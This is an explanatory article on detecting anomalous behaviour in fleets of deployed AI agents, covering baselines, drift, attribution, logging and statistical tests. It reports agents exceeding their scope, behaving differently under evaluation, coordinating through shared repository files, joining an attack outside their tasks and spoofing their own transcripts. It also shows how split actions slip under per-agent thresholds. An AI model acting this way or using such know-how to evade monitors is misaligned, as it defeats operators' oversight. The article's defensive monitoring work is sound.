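# Monitoring deployed AI agents: comparing each agent with its own history or with its fleet

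## What an agent's behaviour can be compared with

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language), chooses and takes steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and look after servers. An organisation that runs hundreds or thousands of agents cannot have people read everything they do, so it measures their behaviour and looks for unusual readings. To judge whether a reading is unusual, the operator can compare it with the same agent's past behaviour, the behaviour of other agents, or a limit set in advance. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent on the same day.

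### Agents, fleets and traces

In their guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list the parts of an agentic AI system: the model, external tools, external data, a memory and a planning procedure. A tool is a function that the agent can call, for example to send an email or change a database record. Some agents also create sub-agents that each do part of the job.

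An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and session. An *agent version* is a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and settings, which many instances can share. The *fleet* is all the agents that one operator monitors together. A retailer with 300 copies of a refund agent and 50 copies of a stock-ordering agent has 350 instances, two versions and one fleet. If the retailer rewrites the refund agent's instructions, all 300 refund instances move to a new version at once, while the other 50 instances are unchanged.

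A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, messages and results. Operators cannot always record all of this, because a supplier may keep an agent's prompts and internal reasoning confidential. *TraceAegis* (2025) presents a system for detecting abnormal agent behaviour that uses only the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the order of the calls. An operator can collect these at the gateway the calls pass through, without seeing the agent's internals. The operator can then count things in the traces, and a monitor compares those counts.

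Operators also test agents before release, but tests can miss problems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn in a guide that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary work. Agents can also chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated, which makes the risks hard to assess fully before deployment. Access controls can miss problems too. In one of the guide's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. However, a record of the agent's previous months would presumably show many patches and no deleted logs.

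Agents that exceed their scope seem to be common, though the figures come from surveys that security vendors paid for. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey of 202 enterprises. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), based on 445 responses, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Because both surveys count organisations with at least one case, they don't give the rate per agent that an operator would need to estimate how many real problems a fleet produces in a week.

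Anomaly detection means learning what is normal and flagging departures from it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to describe the problem beforehand. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, converged on it as the most practical approach, and one of them called it the best available way to catch threats that have not occurred before. But they also said that in cybersecurity, manually written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags, and that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behaviour.

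### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which keeps one job and one identity for months. The company counts each agent's outbound write actions per 100 tasks. These are actions that change something outside the agent's workspace, such as sending an email, editing a customer record or uploading a file. Each agent has its own usual level, and these levels average 10 across the fleet.

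The agents differ from one another, and each also varies from day to day. The *standard deviation* measures both kinds of spread. It is a typical distance from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. If the values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 68% lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. In this fleet the *between-agent* standard deviation is 4, so roughly two thirds of the agents have usual levels between 6 and 14. The *within-agent* standard deviation is 1, so an agent with a usual level of 6 will score between 5 and 7 on about two days in three.

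A reading from a randomly chosen agent on a randomly chosen day varies both because agents differ from each other and because each agent changes from day to day. The variances of independent sources add, so the standard deviation of all the fleet's daily readings is √(4² + 1²) = √17, or about 4.12. An alert set three standard deviations above the fleet average of 10 therefore has a threshold of 10 + 3 × 4.12, or about 22.4.

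A *z-score* puts any reading on this scale:

z = (reading − average) ÷ standard deviation

Agent A usually scores 6, but one day it scores 12. Its z-score against its own history is (12 − 6) ÷ 1 = 6. Under a normal distribution, a score that high would occur by chance about once in a billion days, though real behaviour produces extreme values more often than that distribution predicts. Its z-score against the fleet is (12 − 10) ÷ 4.12, or about 0.5. About 310 of the 1,000 agents score higher than 12 on an ordinary day, and the fleet threshold does not flag the change.

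Agent B sends order confirmations and usually scores 22. The fleet threshold is only 0.4 higher, so B crosses it on about 36% of ordinary days, or 11 days a month. Each crossing raises a *false alarm*, an alert when nothing is wrong.

| | Usual level | Today's reading | z-score, own history | z-score, fleet | Alert at 3, own history | Alert at 3, fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 | 12 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
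| Agent B | 22 | 23 | 1.0 | 3.2 | No | Yes |

Even with nothing wrong, the fleet threshold would produce between one and two alerts on an average day. Nearly all of them would come from the half-dozen agents whose usual levels are above 20.

A high z-score shows only that a reading is unusual. Agent A may have started to leak files, or somebody may have given it a new job that involves more email.

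### Whom to compare with, and over which period

To set an alert level, operators have to choose whose behaviour to compare the agent's with and which period to take that behaviour from. They tend to treat these two decisions as one.

Comparing agent A with its own past relies on an *own-history baseline*, a statistical description of what one agent usually does, learned from its past traces. A *fleet threshold* comes from the spread of behaviour across all the agents and applies to every agent alike. A *peer group* is a subset of agents with similar work, which the operator compares with one another over the same period. Agent B looks extreme in a fleet that averages 10, but if forty other agents also send order confirmations and score between 19 and 24, B is ordinary among its peers. An operator can also set a *fixed limit* based on what is permitted rather than on what agents usually do,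 such as 30 outbound writes per 100 tasks for any agent.

Groups of agents can be compared without choosing a measure in advance. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for actions that one group takes disproportionately often relative to others, and directs human reviewers to those actions. This requires a second group for comparison, but the reviewers don't need a prior list of misbehaviours.

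A *frozen reference* is a baseline that the operator estimates once, for instance in January, and then leaves unchanged. A *rolling reference* is a baseline that the monitor continually recomputes from a recent window, such as the last 30 days. The operator can also compare agents with one another on the same day, which requires no stored history.

The choice between a frozen and a rolling reference matters most when behaviour changes slowly. *Drift* is a gradual change made of steps too small to notice individually. Suppose Agent A had risen from 6 to 12 over 60 days, by a tenth of a point a day, which is a tenth of its normal daily variation. On day 60 a frozen reference still takes 6 as A's normal level, so the z-score is 6, as it was for the sudden jump. But the average of the preceding 30 days has climbed to about 10.5, so a rolling reference puts A only a point and a half above normal.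 With either reference, the operator has to know how much ordinary variation to expect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this a precondition for any claim to detect drift, and proposes running an agent repeatedly through the same kind of scenario to find where normal variation ends.

The phrase "fleet-wide threshold" confuses the two decisions, because it can mean either a norm that the operator learned from the whole fleet at some earlier time or a comparison with what the other agents are doing now. On most days the two give the same result. But suppose that on the last day of a quarter, every department closes its books and each of the 1,000 agents makes 5 more outbound writes per 100 tasks than usual, raising the fleet average from 10 to 15. Against last month's threshold of 22.4, about 37 agents trigger alerts, compared with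 one or two on a normal day. If the monitor instead computes the average from that day's readings, the threshold rises to 27.4 and the count stays at one or two.

A same-day comparison cancels out any change that all the agents share. At the end of a quarter, this spares the operator about 35 pointless investigations. But if a faulty instruction had added the same 5 writes to every agent, the same-day comparison would have hidden the fault completely, while a comparison with last month's norm would at least have produced a suspicious cluster of alerts. An operator who reports only that they use a fleet-wide threshold has therefore left out whether it is based on the same day or an earlier period, which determines whether a shared change triggers alerts.

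In *coordinated deviation*, several agents depart from expected behaviour together because they influence one another or follow a shared plan. The end-of-quarter rush does not qualify, since the agents are only responding to the same workload. Suppose 40 of the agents split a forbidden upload between them, so that each makes one extra write per 100 tasks, an increase of one within-agent standard deviation. If the alert threshold is three standard deviations, only about one of the 40 would trigger an alert when compared with its own history, and that alert would be hard to distinguish from the usual false alarms. The fleet average would rise by 0.04 writes per 100 tasks.

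*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) attributes a similar blind spot to how companies divide up monitoring. In its example, one team watches general-support agents, which resolve 84% of cases on their own, and another watches account-management agents, which resolve 69%. Both teams find their agents within established baselines and report normal operations. Neither team can notice a pattern that runs across both systems, because each system has its own baseline and nobody correlates the two.

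Existing security products for human users already mix several comparisons. Microsoft's monitoring product Sentinel checks whether an action is uncommon for the user, for the user's peers and for the whole organisation. The look-back period for the user's own habits is 10 days. For peers and the organisation, it is 180 days for the type of action, 90 days for the country of connection and 30 days for the browser. Sentinel recompiles these baselines each time it uses them, so all of them are rolling references. A user who takes up a new habit will therefore probably look normal by the 10-day check within a couple of weeks, but may look odd among peers for much longer. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* describes the analysis as running across "the time and peer group horizon", which is much the same pair of decisions.

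### From intrusion detection to AI agents

Most of these ideas predate AI agents by decades. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which assumed that break-ins and abuse would show up as abnormal patterns in a computer's audit records, its log of who did what. The model kept profiles, which were statistical descriptions of how a user or group of users normally used a file, a program or another resource. Denning offered several tests for abnormality. One compared a count, such as the number of failed passwords in a short time, with a fixed limit. Another took the mean and standard deviation of past observations and flagged any new value too many standard deviations from the mean, which is the z-score test applied to Agent A. Denning pointed out that this test needs no prior knowledge of what is normal, and that what is normal can differ considerably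 between users.

NIDES, a successor system at the research institute SRI, learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole, and kept updating its profiles. Commercial products followed under the name "user behaviour analytics". According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the research firm Gartner coined the term "user and entity behaviour analytics" in 2015, when the method spread from people to "entities" such as servers, routers and connected devices. It is mainly used against insiders and against outsiders with stolen passwords, whose activity looks authorised to other security tools.

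AI agents are the latest entities to be covered by behaviour analytics. BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* reports that the security company Exabeam introduced behaviour analytics for agents in September 2025, through a link with what is now Google Gemini Enterprise, and has since released an expanded version. Exabeam says it was the first to do this. In *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, Exabeam's Findlay Whitelaw explained why baselines made for employees do not transfer to agents. An employee working at three in the morning may deserve a second look, but an agent may legitimately run all night. Agents can also call on dozens of services within seconds for a single task. Whitelaw concludes that the question is whether behaviour is unusual "for that specific agent". Whitelaw is in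 effect recommending own-history baselines, which Exabeam sells.

Many security teams do not yet have a safe baseline for their agents' behaviour. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reported on a survey, published by the security firm Abnormal AI in early November 2026, in which 46% of security professionals said they were unable to establish one. However, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at setting and maintaining such baselines. About half said they keep baselines for AI agents, against 76% for user sign-ins. When asked where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents, more than three times the share of the next most common answer.

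Abnormal AI has an interest in these results, because a month earlier it had launched a product called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*). The answers are also opinions about performance, not measurements of what anyone detected, and some are hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents believed that their organisations were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses, including agents) than from people, even though far fewer of them keep baselines for such accounts. The survey is decent evidence that teams disagree about whether they have a usable picture of normal agent behaviour, but weak evidence of how good those pictures are.

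One respondent, the security chief of a software company, described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Pogorelec writes that in such a case the network traffic may be visible but its source unclear, particularly if the agent was created for a single job or ran several layers deep inside another process.

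## Deciding what counts as one agent and what to record

An agent that runs once for 30 seconds has no earlier runs to compare it with. But other copies of it have probably done the same job many times, so the operator can treat all the copies as one agent and use their combined history. To build any baseline, the operator has to decide which runs count as the same agent and keep logs detailed enough to group them that way.

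### Whose history to use

The narrowest unit is a single instance. Its history includes no other instance's behaviour, but it grows only while the instance runs. This unit suits long sessions, such as a coding agent working on one project for a week.

A persistent identity is a name and a set of credentials that outlast any single run, such as "invoice agent, Leeds office". Each of the 1,000 agents in the invented fleet has one. Suppose Agent A handles 600 tasks a day and makes its usual 6 outbound writes per 100 tasks, or 36 writes a day. If the writes occur independently, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of √36 = 6, or 1 per 100 tasks, which is A's within-agent variation. After 30 days, the record for this identity covers 18,000 tasks. However, one bad run of a few tasks is too small to notice in a day's total, and the operator can replace the model without changing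 the agent's name.

A version gathers data much faster. At Agent A's pace, the retailer's 300 refund agents handle 180,000 tasks a day, so a baseline is ready almost immediately. But averaging across the version dilutes changes in any one copy. If a single copy doubles its writes, the version's average rises by only a third of one per cent. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances. At that scale, one faulty copy would be even harder to detect. A version's history works for questions about the whole version, or when the copies are interchangeable.

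Agents running the same version often do different jobs. If 40 of the refund agents serve business customers, whose refunds need more emails, the version's baseline mixes two jobs. A separate baseline for each role within the version fixes this, and those 40 agents still supply 24,000 tasks a day. A role baseline also hides differences between copies, though less than the version's baseline does, and somebody has to keep the role labels correct. It is usually the best choice for short-lived agents.

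The history can also be kept for each user the agent acts for. A person who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day produces about 400 in a working month. That is enough to learn the person's habits and perhaps to notice a stolen account, but a user's history doesn't show which of several agents misbehaved. Grouping by user suits assistants that act only when asked.

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics* makes similar choices. The company models the user for chatbots, and the agent's activity across a chain of credentials for semi-autonomous agents such as Claude Code. It models "digital workers" with their own accounts as if they were employees. Exabeam considers this last approach the strongest basis for detection because its existing tools for human users work without modification.

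### An instance that lives for 20 minutes

At Agent A's usual rates, an instance that runs for 20 minutes completes about 8 tasks and makes 0.5 writes on average. A single write would put its rate at 12.5 per 100 tasks, double Agent A's usual level. About two in five normal instances would make at least one write, so a rate calculated from so few tasks can't be used to tell abnormal instances from normal ones.

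The operator can instead treat the whole run as one observation and compare it with earlier runs of the same version in the same role. Fewer than two normal runs in a thousand would contain four or more writes, so it is reasonable to alert on the fourth. With 2,000 runs a day, normal runs would still trigger one to three alerts daily.

A baseline built from other instances is an instance's "own history" only in a loose sense. For short-lived agents, choosing between own history and fleet mostly means choosing whether to compare a run with earlier runs or with others from the same day. The exception is an agent that passes its memory from one run to the next. A harmful instruction stored on Monday can affect every later run, and those runs can be linked only if the agent has a persistent identity.

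Standards bodies have not settled what counts as one agent. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. In November 2026, the project's page at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

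An operator can start logging before deciding what counts as one agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for every run, even one that lasts seconds. If each log entry carries that identifier along with the persistent identity, version, role and requesting user, the operator can later group the entries by any of these fields. Entries that carry only the version can't be separated into runs.

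### Attributing actions to agents

All of this assumes that the logs show which agent did what. Often they don't, because many agents share the same credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system). The system's log then records all their actions under one account, and no analysis of that log alone can reliably tell which agent took which action. This makes it impossible to build a baseline from any one agent's own history.

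Suppose Agent A and 99 others share an account. Each agent's daily count of writes has a standard deviation of 6, so if the counts vary independently, the account's daily total has a standard deviation of √100 × 6 = 60. When A jumps from 6 to 12 writes per 100 tasks, it adds 36 writes a day. That increase is six standard deviations in A's own history but only 0.6 in the account's.

Shared credentials are common because they are convenient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in most organisations, developers create long-lived credentials for software, embed them in configuration files and give them standing permissions that nobody reviews. NIST's *Back to the Future* adds that many people give agents their own credentials. It also points out that a static key does not prove identity, since anyone who holds it can use it.

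Conversely, one agent's history can be split across several identities. A single workflow may use a key for one system and a service account for another, and Exabeam reports that its actions then look like those of several unrelated entities. Each part of the history may look normal on its own.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and keeping a registry of agents that is regularly checked against those actually running. It also matters whether an identity covers a single running copy or a whole role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes identities that expire within minutes, but its example name identifies a role, that of procurement agent. If ten copies use that name, the log won't show which copy took which action unless it also includes a run identifier.

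*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials and performs operations for the agents. This keeps reusable credentials away from the agents, but the system receiving the requests may be able to identify only the intermediary. The intermediary would therefore have to record which agent requested each operation.

When an agent acts with a user's rights, its calls often look exactly like the user's own in the logs, as South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. The agent then has no separate history to use as a baseline, and the user's history fills up with hundreds of rapid calls that no person would make. The remedy is a token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. For agents that operate a web browser as a person would,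 South considers it nearly impossible to tell the agent from the user.

Logging the correct agent's name may not be enough to explain an action. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions are recorded under the procurement agent's name. The operator also needs to know where each request came from.

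Delegation makes this harder, because an agent can create sub-agents that its operator may not see. If an agent creates ten sub-agents and each uploads three files, the parent has uploaded nothing and each sub-agent's total may be normal. The 30 uploads show up only when the parent and its sub-agents are counted together. Ordinary access tokens do not provide that count. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a token in the widely used OAuth system cannot link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

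*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. But *AI Identity* found no deployed standard for verifying each step in a long chain of delegation. Within one organisation, the operator can at least have the software that starts sub-agents record each one's parent. The operator should keep the combined total for a parent and its sub-agents as a separate measure. If the sub-agents' uploads were also added to the parent's own count, the fleet average would count them twice.

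### Which behaviours to measure

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* distinguishes performance measures, such as response time, from behavioural measures, such as the choice of tools. Subtle drift should appear first in the behavioural measures, according to the guidance. The most useful behavioural measures can each reveal a problem, but ordinary changes in the agent's work also affect them.

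| Measure | What a change can reveal | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | A runaway loop, mass copying or deletion | A backlog or the end of a quarter |
| Mix of tools | Work outside the agent's job, perhaps after an attacker's instructions | A new kind of task, or a renamed tool |
| Data touched | Collection of records unrelated to the task | An audit, or customers with long histories |
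| Destinations | Data or money going to an unfamiliar recipient | A new supplier or customer |
| Order of calls | A skipped approval, or an upload straight after reading a secret | Retries after an outage, or a revised procedure |
| Cost per task | Repeated failures or hidden extra work | Longer documents or harder questions |
| Contacts with other agents | A new channel or a shared plan | A reorganised workflow |
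| Refusals and escalations | More: attempted misuse or confusion. Fewer: an agent that no longer asks for approval | A difficult batch of cases, or a new approval policy |

Some of these need a summary number. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard for monitoring agents, suggests measuring how concentrated an agent's payments are with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the recipients' squared shares. An agent that pays ten suppliers equally scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and one that pays a single recipient scores 1. A sharp rise might mean that someone is diverting money, or that one large invoice fell due.

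The exact order of calls is a poor measure for most agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical. Checking for orderings that matter, such as approval before payment, is more practical.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking message rates between agents, error rates for each pair of agents and new communication paths. But agents can also communicate through shared resources. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents left one another messages by creating directories in a shared software repository. A monitor that counted only direct messages would have missed these.

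### Correcting for the mix of tasks

An agent's average can change a great deal while its behaviour on each kind of task stays the same. Suppose Agent A makes 2 outbound writes per 100 queries and 22 per 100 complaints. Queries are normally 80% of its work, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6 per 100 tasks. If a faulty product then raises complaints to half of the work, the overall rate becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 22 = 12, which gives a z-score of 6 against A's own history.

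| Day | Share of queries | Writes per 100 queries | Writes per 100 complaints | Overall rate | Rate expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 2 | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| More complaints | 50% | 2 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| Changed behaviour | 80% | 9.5 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Hidden change | 100% | 6 | none handled | 6 | 2 |

To avoid mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the agent, the operator can compare queries with past queries and complaints with past complaints. For a single figure, it can multiply each task type's usual rate by that type's share of today's work, add the results and compare the total with today's actual overall rate. Epidemiologists use much the same correction to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations.

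The correction also reveals problems that don't show up in the plain average. On the last day in the table, A handles only queries, and its overall rate is an ordinary 6 even though its rate on queries has tripled.

Splitting the data makes some comparisons noisier. On a usual day A handles 480 queries and 120 complaints. By the same calculation as before, the daily standard deviation is about 0.65 writes per 100 for queries and 4.3 for complaints. An alert set at three standard deviations would therefore trigger when the query rate rises by about 2 writes per 100 or the complaint rate rises by about 13. Pooling a week of complaints lowers their threshold to about 5 but delays the alert. Very narrow task types would leave too few cases to compare.

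The task labels should come from the work queue, because an agent that labels its own tasks can make an unusual action look normal by filing it under a task type in which such actions are common. The operator should also track the mix of task types, since an agent that suddenly receives or chooses different work may be a problem even if it does that work in the usual way. AWS warns that teams who fail to distinguish changed inputs from changed responses end up fixing the wrong thing.

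### How much to log

The simplest log records only the name of each tool and the time of the call. That is enough to measure how often an agent acts, the mix of tools it uses and the order in which it calls them. It omits the arguments, which are the details the agent passes to the tool, such as an email's recipient or a file's name. Without them, "read file, send email" could describe an agent sending a customer an invoice or one sending the whole customer list to a stranger. If an agent does everything through a single tool that runs commands, installing a patch and deleting the firewall logs look the same in the log.

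Arguments show what an agent did, and its recorded reasoning may help explain why. An agent may upload a file because its user asked, or because it followed instructions hidden in a web page. Wijk and colleagues could establish from the agents' reasoning that they joined the attack on the AI company Hugging Face despite recognising it was outside their assigned tasks. Written reasoning can still be incomplete or misleading, so it is better used to investigate an alert than to decide that an action was safe.

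TechInformed reports that the six national agencies advise operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions. The agencies also warn that such logs are very large, often repetitive and loosely structured. Extra detail in an agent's own record does not help if the agent can alter that record. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained spoofed passages, and the agents had worked out how to run a different command from the one shown. A gateway that the agent cannot modify should therefore keep a separate record of the calls.

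Fuller logs also collect other people's information. Sharif notes that they can contain customer identities, payment recipients, document contents and login data, and would require operators to encrypt the logs, limit how long they keep them and allow for legally required deletion. Baselines can be sensitive too, especially when each user has a separate one, because a description of an employee's agent partly describes the employee. South describes a deep tension, since the records that make an agent accountable can also be used to track its user across services.

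Operators can avoid some of this by storing the facts that the monitor needs instead of the content. For an email, these might be the number of attachments, a sensitivity label and a coded version of the recipient's address, which lets the monitor detect new recipients without identifying them. The code should depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone could encode a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Operators can also delete old traces and keep only the averages and standard deviations, but then they cannot recalculate the baseline if they later divide the tasks or agents differently.

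## Building a baseline from an agent's own history

To build a baseline for one agent, an operator chooses a period of ordinary work, summarises each measure over that period, and adjusts for time of day and workload. The monitor then scores new behaviour against the baseline, and the operator decides which new data to add to it. Researchers developed most of these steps in the 1990s for phone accounts and computer programs, whose behaviour is in some ways easier to learn than a language-model agent's.

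### Choosing a learning period

The learning period should cover the agent's normal range of work and contain none of the problems the monitor should catch. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for each agent. If a two-week period misses the end of a month, the first month-end will probably look abnormal.

Making sure that the baseline period is clean is harder. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, a study of cloned mobile phones, Fawcett and Provost (1997) learned each customer's habits from 30 days without fraud. They could identify such days because customers had disputed the fraudulent calls on their bills. They also waited two weeks before collecting the data, to allow time for recent fraud to be discovered. An agent's operator has no equivalent of disputed bills, so somebody has to review a sample of the traces, starting with rarely used tools and unfamiliar destinations.

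An operator can also generate examples of normal behaviour by giving the agent artificial tasks. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour both by running a program in as many normal ways as possible and by recording its live use. Live traces are the better main source for AI agents, which may behave differently when tested, but artificial tasks can fill gaps, such as when the recordings don't cover a month-end.

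### Allowing for time and workload

Many agents' activity varies with the time of day, so an average over the whole day can hide a burst of uploads at night. The operator could compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, but a four-week learning period gives only four values for each of the week's 168 hours. A few broad blocks, such as working hours, nights and weekends, give steadier averages. Fawcett and Provost divided the day into five parts, and their best single indicator of fraud was the sudden appearance of evening calls on accounts that normally had none.

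Workload matters because a busy agent does more of everything. For a count such as outbound writes, the operator can multiply the agent's usual rate by the number of tasks that day to get an expected count. The standard deviation is again the square root of the expected count, so the z-score becomes:

z = (actual count − expected count) ÷ √(expected count)

Agent A usually makes 6 writes per 100 tasks. The table shows its scores on three different days.

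| Day | Tasks | Writes | Writes per 100 tasks | Expected writes | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workload | 600 | 72 | 12 | 36 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Busy | 900 | 70 | 7.8 | 54 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Quiet Sunday | 150 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |

Without the correction, the busy day's 70 writes would score (70 − 36) ÷ 6 = 5.7 and trigger an alert. The Sunday rate is as high as the first day's, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a quarter as many tasks. If writes tend to come in bursts, the square root understates the normal spread, and the operator should instead use the standard deviation measured during the learning period.

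### Percentile limits for skewed counts

A z-score works poorly when a few legitimate values are far larger than the rest. Suppose that in 1,000 past tasks an agent read 2 customer records in 900 tasks, 10 records in 80, 50 records in 15, and 400 records in 5. The mean is 5.35 and the standard deviation is 28.6, nearly all of it due to the five largest tasks. An alert set at three standard deviations above the mean would fire only if a task read more than 91 records. A new task that reads 80 records has a z-score of 2.6 and would not trigger the alert, even though only 5 of the previous 1,000 tasks read at least that many.

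A percentile limit depends on the rank of the past values, so the size of the largest ones does not distort it. To find the 99th percentile, the operator sorts the *n* past values from smallest to largest and takes this one:

position of the limit = 0.99 × n, rounded up

With 1,000 tasks, the limit is the 990th value, which is 50 records, so the task that reads 80 triggers an alert. The method needs plenty of data, because a small sample such as thirty daily totals is too small to locate the top 1%. The best available limit is then the highest of the 30. An ordinary new day has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding it, or about one false alarm a month for each measure.

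In *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection* (2009), Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues calculated 99th-percentile limits for each of 350 employees' computers at a large company. The limits for the number of network connections in 15 minutes ranged from about 50 to 7,000. A limit set so that 1% of one week's readings exceeded it did not always produce a 1% alarm rate the following week.

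### Measuring a change in the mix of tools

An agent can keep the same total while doing different things. Suppose Agent A still makes 36 writes a day, but the share of emails falls from 80% to 50%, record edits stay at 15%, and file uploads rise from 5% to 35%. The z-score for total writes is zero. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures the distance between the usual mix P and the current mix Q by comparing both with their midpoint M:

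M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence adds up how far each tool's share differs from its share in the midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon result ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no tool in common.

For Agent A, the midpoint is 65% emails, 15% edits and 20% uploads. KL from the midpoint is about 0.140 for the usual mix and 0.093 for the current one, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.12. Whether 0.12 is high depends on the number of writes, because small samples rarely match the usual mix exactly. With 36 writes, chance alone typically produces about 0.01 and rarely more than 0.05, so Agent A's change is well outside the range expected from chance.

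The normal range of divergence has to come from the agent's own data. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose use of low-risk tools fell from 72% of its calls to 26%. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so rules that checked each action separately raised no alert. Its divergence after the change was 0.243, but a sample from the baseline period had scored 0.150. An operator who assumed that normal behaviour would score near zero would have set the alert level far too low.

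An agent's behaviour can also become erratic while its average stays the same. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore pairs Jensen-Shannon divergence with the ratio of current to past variance. If Agent A began to alternate between 4 and 8 writes per 100 tasks, its average would still be 6 and no day would score above 2, but its variance would quadruple.

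### Learning which call follows which

None of these scores accounts for the order of an agent's actions. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) developed a simple way to learn that order for computer programs. They recorded a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and moved a short window along the record. For each call, they listed which calls appeared one place later, two places later, and so on within the window. They scored a new record by the share of its pairs of calls that were missing from this list.

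The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose an invoice agent always looks up the supplier, reads the invoice, requests approval and sends the payment, in that order. The monitor pairs each call with each of the next three and records how far apart they are. If the agent then sends a payment before requesting approval, call counts don't reveal the change, because each call still occurs once. But of the six ordered pairs in the new trace, only "look up supplier, then read invoice" appears in the baseline the same distance apart. The other five are new, a mismatch rate of 83%.

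Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. To cover as many normal variations as possible, they sent 112 artificial messages, which generated over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting list had only about 1,500 entries, and calls after the first 3,000 added almost none. Four known attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program, produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 5.3%. Normal runs had almost no mismatches, so even these low rates were noticeable. The method ignored each call's arguments, and Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, since the calls would be normal.

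Sendmail's code is fixed, but an AI agent may complete the same task in several valid orders. A medical triage agent might refer a patient to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. *TraceAegis* learns from past traces which tools are interchangeable and which must come before others. It then checks whether the content of the calls makes sense together, to catch errors such as referring a patient with foot pain to an ear specialist. In tests on healthcare and corporate purchasing, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours, its F1 scores were 0.93 and 0.96. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abnormal traces caught, and 1 is perfect. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, which would take work to prepare for a varied fleet.

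### Deciding when to update the baseline

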